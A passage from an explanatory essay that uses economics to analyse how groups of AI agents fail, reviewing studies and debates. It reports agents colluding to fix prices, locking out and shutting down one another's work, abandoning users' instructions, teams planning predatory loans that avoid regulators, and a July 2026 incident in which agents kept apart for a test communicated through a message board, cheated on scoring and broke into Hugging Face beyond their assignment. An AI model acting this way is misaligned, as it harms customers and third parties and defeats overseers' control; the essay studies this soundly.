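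The outcome is different if nobody has solved alignment yet. Greenblatt supposes B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If B pauses for a month to work on alignment, it stays ahead in a third of cases. If the work succeeds half the time, B wins with an aligned AI in a sixth of cases, down from half. So caution can be a serious disadvantage in a race, but in this calculation the disadvantage comes from alignment being unsolved.

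Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He finds the thesis convincing only if AI is misaligned or a small group ends up with power. He doesn't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would all lose power if truthful AI could warn them. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This may be less reassuring for people who aren't leaders, since it allows for most people losing their influence.

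Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the thesis and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, about 20 companies develop advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more resources. The few who insist on the truth launch fewer AI companies and lose ground. The AI isn't fully truthful, though it doesn't seek power. Davidson doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either fix it or fail badly.

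### Bargaining by AI agents

If the remaining harm comes from people failing to make deals, AI might help them do so. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could make private bargaining easy enough to handle many externalities that now need regulation. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. A family whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks for using their street, and a truck's agent would pay or take another route. The family could let a neighbor in labor drive through for free. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a group and set a single price.

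Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to make it much cheaper to search, negotiate and enforce contracts. But they warn that people can each have good reason to use an agent and still end up with a worse market than they could have had. They give externalities between agents, imperfect alignment and unequal information as reasons, and leave the overall effect on welfare to future evidence. A reader of Krier's essay gave an example from hiring. AI lets job seekers send out masses of tailored résumés, so a tailored résumé no longer shows that the applicant is serious. This makes it harder to match people to jobs, even though every agent serves its user.

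The ten firms could bargain their way out of their problem if each had a loyal negotiating agent and contracts were free to write and enforce. Each firm gains 5 by deploying its AI agent and imposes a loss of 1 on every firm, including itself, so they all deploy and each loses 5. The negotiators could draft a contract that requires all ten to hold back but is void unless all ten sign. Once nine have signed, the last firm gets 0 if it signs and loses 5 if it doesn't, so it signs.

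But a negotiator that cares only about its own firm can do better by announcing early that it will never sign. The other nine then lose only 1 each if they hold back without it, but 5 each if the deal collapses. The firm that refused gains 4, so all ten negotiators have the same reason to refuse.

| Agreement | Each firm that holds back | Each firm that deploys | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
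| None | – | −5 | −50 |
| Six firms | −4 | 1 | −20 |
| Nine firms | −1 | 4 | −5 |
| All ten | 0 | – | 0 |

If firms are free to stay out, an agreement among six can last. If one of the six left, the other five would gain nothing by holding back, so they would deploy, and the firm that left would lose 5 instead of 4. A seventh member would have a reason to leave, because the other six would still hold back and it would go from losing 3 to gaining 1. Free bargaining therefore recovers 30 of the 50 that the firms lose. To recover the rest, someone has to make every firm take part, or all the negotiators have to commit to the all-or-nothing contract before any can refuse. Smarter agents don't obviously make the problem easier, because being better at making commitments can help them either sign or refuse.

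Bargaining also has to start from clear rights. If each firm has a right not to be harmed, a firm that wants to deploy must pay the other nine at least 1 each, and that total of 9 is more than the 4 it would gain. If each firm has a right to deploy, the others must pay it at least 4 to hold back. Together they would save 9, but each would like the others to pay, and a firm that never planned to deploy could threaten to do so just to get paid. Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional. He would begin with the rights courts already recognize and leave changes to democratic politics.

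A right not to be harmed gives every firm a veto. Suppose one firm's AI agent is worth 12 to it, so it can pay the other nine firms up to 11 in total. Paying them 1 each would benefit everyone, but the deal fails if they all ask for 1.5. Krier suggests that sellers privately enter the least they would accept into software that makes one joint offer, and says honesty would then be the best strategy, but that depends on how the software sets the price. If everyone gets the highest amount entered, a firm that enters 1.2 instead of 1 raises everyone's payment, and the deal still goes through at a total of 10.8. If an outsider sets the price, firms no longer gain by exaggerating, but one firm with an unusually large loss can block a deal that is worthwhile overall. Krier would also tax people on the price they claim, which makes exaggeration expensive.

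Firms with poor negotiators can end up worse off than if they had never bargained. Suppose the nine negotiators estimate that a deployment will cost their firms 0.4 each, when it will cost them 1 each. A firm with an ordinary AI agent can then buy all nine permissions for 3.6 and gain 0.4, while the ten firms together lose 5. Krier expects good agents to become cheap and proposes public vouchers for people who can't afford one. But even identical agents may serve people unequally, because some people have more preferences for an agent to get wrong. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mainly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things.

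Better agents don't help people who have nothing to trade. Suppose the AI agent worth 12 would also put ten workers out of a job. If they have a right to their jobs, the firm must pay them to give those jobs up. If they don't, they must pay the firm not to use the agent, and workers without savings can't, however well their own agents negotiate. The result can be efficient either way, as it was on the farm where landless people starved. Krier recognizes that a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute her land cheaply because she needs cash now. He suggests giving people computing credits, and deciding some community matters by equal votes instead of by payment.

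Equal votes only help if the government respects them. Krier admits that a government can break its own promises, because no higher authority can enforce them, and he hopes that public records and automated audits will make this harder. People who worry about gradual disempowerment doubt that a government would keep such safeguards once it no longer needed its citizens. Krier also leaves catastrophic risks to the state, since nobody can bargain with someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen. His proposal is most convincing for noise, traffic and local pollution, where the parties are known, the harm is limited and a court can enforce the deal.

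### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Kulveit answered Davidson by separating two meanings of "aligned". In the weaker sense, an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks disempowerment could happen even with such AI. In the stronger sense, an AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Kulveit agrees that disempowerment would require misalignment in this sense. Davidson replied that if AI were aligned even in the weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. So agreeing on a definition would settle only part of their dispute.

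Kulveit also expects governments and companies to align AI with the institution, not with the person who nominally runs it. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how. A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power unnoticed, since it took rebellions and an execution. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the change coming and adjust the AI's goals. Kulveit is partly rejecting the premise that every AI serves its user, because an AI that serves a ministry against its minister's wishes doesn't serve its user unless the ministry is the user.

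Other cases depend on which of a person's wishes the AI should serve. One commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have warned him against price controls. He didn't ask, or didn't listen. Someone with an aligned AI might do the same, because people often want a good future but also want nobody to question their beliefs. If the AI respects the second wish, its user may come to harm, but overriding that wish takes some control away from the user.

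| Disagreement | Mainly about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is an AI aligned if it skips board meetings when told to? | The word | Saying whether it must follow instructions or protect interests |
| Is an AI aligned if it serves a ministry and not the minister? | The word | Naming the user |
| Will institutions build AI that serves individual people? | Facts | Studying whose instructions their systems put first |
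| Does it cost much to keep people in charge? | Facts | Comparing similar firms with and without human approval |
| Do smarter agents find it easier to reach agreements? | Facts | Testing groups of weaker and stronger agents |
| Will people ask AI for advice and act on it? | Facts | Following real decisions in which AI gave a warning |

Whether people should hand decisions to aligned AI is partly a question of values. Davidson thinks refusing could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could make better decisions on their behalf. If all that matters is how well people's lives go, his argument is strong once there is good evidence that the AI is aligned. Someone who thinks people should govern themselves would object even if every decision turned out well. Economists could include that concern by counting influence over decisions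 as part of welfare, but they would first have to decide how much prosperity that influence is worth.

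## Experiments with groups of AI agents

The dispute over what loyal AI would fix relies largely on imagined cases. Experiments can test the narrower question of whether groups of AI agents fail because their interests conflict. Collective action problems require conflicting interests, and a harmful externality requires that someone gains from an action that hurts someone else. If groups also fail when every agent wants the same thing, or when no agent has anything to gain, something else must explain the failure.

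### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a textbook collective action problem. In its simulation, four AI agents each manage the electricity of one member of an energy community. After using its own battery, each member still needs 2.75 kWh a night, and the four can draw on a shared reserve. An agent can also switch off some of its demand, contribute spare electricity during the day or use the public grid. In the prompt, each agent is told to keep its own service going and warned that heavy use of the reserve can leave the group with less later. No agent is told to preserve the reserve, and the agents can't communicate.

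The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts at 30 and regrows fastest when half full. The members together need 11 kWh a night. In the scarcest condition, the reserve regains 9.2 kWh a day when half full, 6.9 when it holds 15 kWh and nothing when empty. The researchers varied only the speed of regrowth. They ran each condition ten times for 24 rounds with each of three models, using four copies of the same model in each run. The table shows how far the reserve fell below half of its capacity, averaged over all rounds.

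| Fastest possible regrowth (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.2 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

In the scarcest condition, the members nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. Together they needed only about 1.8 kWh a night more than the reserve could replace when half full. Ignoring wear on the reserve, they could have sustained it if each had given up less than half a kWh of a nightly demand of 10 kWh. Instead, they met nearly all their needs at first and ran short in the second half of the run.

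Their interests did conflict, because an agent that saves electricity bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with three others. But this conflict needn't empty the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four purely self-interested members would do if each valued service in the next round at 95 percent of service now. These members never let the reserve fall below half. At 90 percent they drain it in both scarce conditions, with shortfalls of 35.6 and 58.2 percent, very close to Grok's. (Service ten rounds away counts for 60 percent of service today at the higher rate and 35 percent at the lower one.)

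An economist would therefore have predicted the result only by assuming that the agents were impatient. The payoffs alone don't determine whether that assumption is right, but the agents' instruction to keep service going for as long as the run lasted seems to call for patience.

The agents may also have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to coordinate, and the experiment can't separate these causes. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall in the scarcest condition to 10.2 percent but didn't help the other two models. A useful follow-up would have one copy of a model manage all four members. That copy would have no neighbors to exploit, so if it also drained the reserve, the conflict of interest would not be the main cause.

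### Price fixing and a turf war

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where each aimed to maximize its own profit. All paid the same wholesale price and sold the same product. If everyone pays 10 and one seller charges 15, another can take its customers by charging 14.99, and in a single round this undercutting should push the price down to about 10. The agents avoided undercutting one another. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

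Economists expect this kind of price agreement when the same sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose three sellers share a profit of 90 per round at a high price, 30 each. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all of the 90 once, then earns nothing in the price war that follows. Keeping the price high pays if the seller values next round's profit at more than two thirds of this round's. With eight sellers, the threshold rises to seven eighths, so agreements should be harder to sustain. Anthropic doesn't report whether they were harder to sustain, and gives no average prices, so its account supports the general prediction but not the one about the number of sellers.

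Better cooperation between agents would have helped in the energy community, but in this market the sellers harmed buyers by resolving the conflict among themselves. Anthropic's suggestion of a forum where agents agree on common practices might likewise ease crowding in a job queue, but it would also help sellers fix prices.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions. Each had to move the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking one another out and shutting down one another's work. The outcomes differed between models even though the payoffs were the same, while an economist would expect conflict whenever three parties want exclusive control of one thing. In 120 runs per model, agents based on Mythos 5 reached a truce 98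 percent of the time, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

Some of these truces went against some users' instructions. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. Agents that never abandon an instruction would have had more difficulty reaching a truce.

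### Written rules and fines

In *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies for collusion in a market with two firms and two products. In this type of market, called a Cournot market, firms choose how much to make, and the price falls as total output rises. An AI agent makes these choices for each firm. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes mostly one product and leaves the other to its rival.

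In one version, the agents faced no rules. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on collusion. In the third, a monitoring program looked for signs that the firms had divided the market and imposed penalties that both firms knew about in advance. A first violation brought a warning, and later ones brought fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm that persisted could lose several rounds of production, but one that changed its behavior could regain good standing.

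The fines are meant to leave an agent that cares only about profit with no reason to collude. This requires *p* × *S* to be at least as large as the extra profit from collusion, where *p* is the chance that the monitor acts and *S* is the expected loss if it does. If dividing the market brings in an extra 100 per round and the monitor acts a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost the firm at least 400.

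The researchers ran each version 90 times with three models, both in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average score, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average score, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average score, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

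The ban reduced collusion for Grok but increased it for GPT-5 Mini, while fines reduced it in all six pairings. Even so, firms received at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs with fines.

This is good evidence for the remedy that economists would suggest. In the companion theory paper, Pierucci and colleagues call it system-level alignment, which they define as the study of how roles, incentives, observability and accountability shape agents' behavior. They describe this as mechanism design, so they used a new term but arrived at an established economic tool. They also attribute collusion to agents that succeed at their own objectives and disregard everyone else's welfare, as an economist would.

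The experiment is less informative about remedies that change the agents themselves, because a ban in a prompt is the weakest of these and the researchers didn't train any model to avoid collusion. The ban also changes how to describe the agents. An agent that divides the market when there are no rules is doing its job, but one that knowingly does so after being told not to is disobeying an instruction, which is individual misalignment.

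It is also unclear how much buyers gained from the fines. The collusion score measures how far the firms specialize, not what customers pay, and the monitor looked for the same signs of specialization that the researchers then scored. In the earlier experiment that this one reproduces, each product sold for 100 minus half the total quantity, and cost one firm 40 per unit to make and the other 50. Ordinary competition would give a price of about 63, and a monopoly run by the cheaper firm would charge 70. But the agents in that experiment often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms did this, each favoring a different product, each product would sell for 57.50, less than under ordinary competition. Firms can therefore specialize without overcharging, so a follow-up should report prices.

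### Conformity without payoffs

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 50 agents that received no payoffs for their choices. The agents in each group were all based on the same model and chose between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one randomly chosen agent, with no memory of earlier steps, saw a list of what all the others supported and stated its own choice. The researchers tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

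One formula described nearly all the results. The chance that an agent chooses opinion A is

½ × {1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}.

Here *m* is A's lead (its share of the group minus the other opinion's share), *h* is the model's own leaning toward A, and *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The next table applies the formula with *β* = 2.

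| Share of the group that holds A | Chance of choosing A, weak leaning (*h* = 0.2) | Chance of choosing A, stronger leaning (*h* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 77% |
| 30% | 31% | 40% |
| 20% | 17% | 23% |
| 10% | 8% | 12% |

A group that starts evenly split moves toward A whether its agents lean toward A strongly or weakly. If only 20 percent hold A, agents with the stronger leaning choose it 23 percent of the time, so its share grows and the group recovers. Agents with the weaker leaning choose it only 17 percent of the time, so its share falls to about 6 percent. The group is then stuck with an opinion that its members would mostly reject if the group were evenly split.

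A group can get stuck like this only if *β* is greater than 1 and the leaning is weaker than √(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*))/*β*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When *β* is 2, the limit is about 0.27. By this test, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs could trap groups based on Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula by starting groups with 95 percent of agents on the disfavored side, and it correctly predicted which groups stayed there and which recovered.

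Temporary pressure can have the same effect. On one question about gender, the researchers took a group of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their position. The group switched sides and didn't switch back after the researchers removed the 35. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

Social influence explains this behavior better than two explanations an economist might offer. The first is coordination failure in the strict sense, in which people stay put because they would be worse off if they changed course alone. These agents would have lost nothing by changing. The second is herding, in which people sensibly copy others who may know more. Copies of one model that see only a list of opinions have no private knowledge to pass on, so copying one another is not a good way for them to learn. The agents also have no payoffs for a tax or fine to change, unless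 someone first adds them.

The experiment is weaker evidence of harm than the word "misalignment" in its title suggests, because it judges alignment only against the model's own leaning and includes trivial pairs such as pizza and pasta. The agents also had almost no information besides the majority's choice, since they couldn't look up facts, give reasons or recall what they had said before. Changing the prompt's wording moved some pairs across the boundary, but the tendency to follow the majority persisted in all five wordings tested and was usually stronger in the larger model of a family.

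### Teams that share a goal

Shen and colleagues compared single agents with teams whose members all worked for the same client. In the consulting tasks, agents acted as managers, specialists and interns and emailed each other. In the software tasks, a project manager divided the work among coders, who approved one another's changes.

In their bank example, a single agent based on Opus 4.1 recognized that the most profitable loans would be predatory and instead proposed programs to improve customers' finances. A team based on the same model proposed 18-month loans with automatic refinancing offers for people in low-income areas, and a plan to attract as little attention from regulators as possible. Shen and colleagues scored the single agent 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

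Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more tasks and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap for Opus 4.1 shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams an average of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72.

The researchers infer from the transcripts that dividing the task was one cause. An agent that only had to search the web or project revenue did so without considering who might get hurt, whereas a single agent saw the whole plan. Another was that some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced way to rank news articles approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't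 test them, for example by giving every agent the full task.

Conflicting payoffs can't explain the gap, because the agents had no pay or careers and served only one client. Economists who study organizations would recognize the danger of narrow jobs, but the teacher in Holmström and Milgrom's example focuses narrowly because doing so can earn her a bonus. The agents gained nothing by neglecting ethics.

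A newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. The sepsis task was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat, and the news task was to recommend articles.

| Setting | Team's ethics deficit, Opus 4.1 | Team's ethics deficit, Opus 4.5 | Improvement in single agents | Improvement in teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.504 |
| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.171 |
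| News | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.213 | 0.213 |

In the consulting and sepsis experiments, the two models differed little as single agents, but their teams behaved very differently. A better model can therefore fix a group failure, but developers may have to test groups to find out whether it has. The gap between single agents and teams was also mostly absent for two OpenAI models, but this is uninformative because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

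*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "society" for large populations of agents that pursue their own objectives under shared rules. It treats a team with one goal, like this one, as a single actor made of several parts. On this view, Shen and colleagues tested the individual alignment of a more complicated actor. That fits the way a client would use the team, since the bank receives one proposal regardless of how many agents wrote it.

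Teams can also fail when ethics isn't involved. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, which together favored the better one. Agents that want the same decision gain nothing by withholding facts. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, while groups based on Mythos 5 did so about 85 percent of the time and groups based on other models only 17 to 36 percent. The groups that chose wrongly relied on the facts all four agents knew, as groups of people often do.

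### Copies that choose alike

Anthropic attributes another set of failures to the similarity of its agents. In one case, 18 agents each gave a branch of code the same name, although they weren't competing for it and would all have been better off with different names. When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have talked to each other.

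Similar agents are more likely to make the same mistake at the same time. If each of ten agents makes a certain mistake 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will make it together once in ten billion tries on average. If they always choose alike, all ten will make it together once in ten tries. An economist who knew that the agents were copies could predict this, just as one would expect banks with the same investments to fail together, but the prediction would be based on correlation, not conflicting interests.

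Some cases involve both the agents' incentives and their similarity. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all do better if nobody defects, Anthropic's agents adopted the same strategy and then all defected at once. The payoffs explain why an agent would defect, and similarity explains why they all did it in the same round. The flooded job queue may have the same two causes, since each agent had a reason to send more requests and each responded in the same way.

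Anthropic also suggests that similarity between models makes collusion easier. The experiment with two firms counts against this as a general rule, because mixed pairs of models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. The profit from collusion was apparently enough to produce it even between different models.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents than any of these studies, though it wasn't a planned experiment. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was running a computer security test with agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 later took part in the break-in. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was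 scored so that they could cheat on it.

Individual misalignment clearly played a part, so the group can't have been the only source of the problem. Some agents were looking for ways to cheat before the board existed, usually because flaws in the test had made their tasks impossible. Agents also went ahead with the break-in even though they recognized it was outside their assignment.

There is also good evidence that the group influenced its members. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already on the board joined the break-in, and participation rose quickly from about 20 percent after one agent showed that it could work. In their written reasoning, agents mentioned the project's value to the group and a wish to help their "peers". METR thinks the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

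However, the 90 percent figure doesn't show what a typical agent would do. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most of those on the board had gone looking for a way around their tasks. To measure the effect of the group, researchers would need to give similar agents the same impossible tasks with and without a board. METR's investigation didn't make that comparison or examine how the behavior arose in training.

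Conflicting interests among the agents explain little here. Economists would expect too few volunteers for experiments that benefit everyone but put the volunteer's own task at risk. Some agents did volunteer, although other agents recruited many of these volunteers when the volunteers had little left to lose. The harm to Hugging Face was an externality, since the company had no part in the test. That describes who was harmed, but the agents' own reasoning is a better guide to why they joined in.

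### Sorting the failures by cause

The table groups the failures by their most likely cause. The last column gives a change that should reduce the failure if that cause is correct.

| Likely cause | Failures | Do conflicting payoffs predict them? | Change that would test the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting payoffs | Drained reserve, price fixing, divided market, turf war | Yes, but not how severe they are | Fines, charges or a single owner |
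| Social influence | Groups stuck with a disfavored opinion; part of the Hugging Face incident | No | Hide what the majority thinks |
| Divided tasks | Less ethical teams, decisions that miss private facts | No | Give every agent the whole task and all the facts |
| Near-identical agents | Duplicate names and projects; part of the job-queue failure and the joint defection | No | Mix models or vary their instructions |

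Researchers have made the relevant change in only a few of these cases. Fines reduced market division, and one agent with all the facts outperformed groups. Single agents also wrote more ethical plans than teams, but they differed from teams in other ways, such as having no colleagues to overrule an objection. For the remaining failures, the cause is inferred from the setup or the transcripts.

Conflicting payoffs therefore explain an important part of the failures, but not all of them. Even where interests conflict, payoffs alone don't predict how severe the failure will be, because different models behaved differently with the same incentives. An economist could fit each result afterward by adding terms for impatience, herding or correlated mistakes, but predicting the next result would require measuring those traits in the models, as De Marzo and colleagues did for conformity.

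These studies don't show how often groups fail, because researchers chose situations where failure seemed likely. Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic cases exist. Many of the experiments also used small or older models, and results for newer or larger models are mixed. Mythos 5 settled conflicts better than its predecessors, but the larger models in De Marzo and colleagues' study tended to conform more. The groups in the energy and two-firm experiments are too small to count as societies by Lee and colleagues' standard, so their results may not apply to a market with thousands of agents.

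None of the experiments shows that fully aligned agents can form a misaligned group, and Großmann made the same point about several earlier ones. The sellers had instructions to maximize profit, which left out customers' interests from the start. The opinion study used the model's own leaning as its standard, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were already trying to cheat. Shen and colleagues came closest, because they tested the same model against the same published rules, both alone and in a team. But their single agents also fell short on some tasks, averaging 5.2 out of 7 when they agreed to write a plan for selling painkillers. A stricter test would select agents that meet the standard every time they work alone, then check whether a team of them also meets it on the same tasks.
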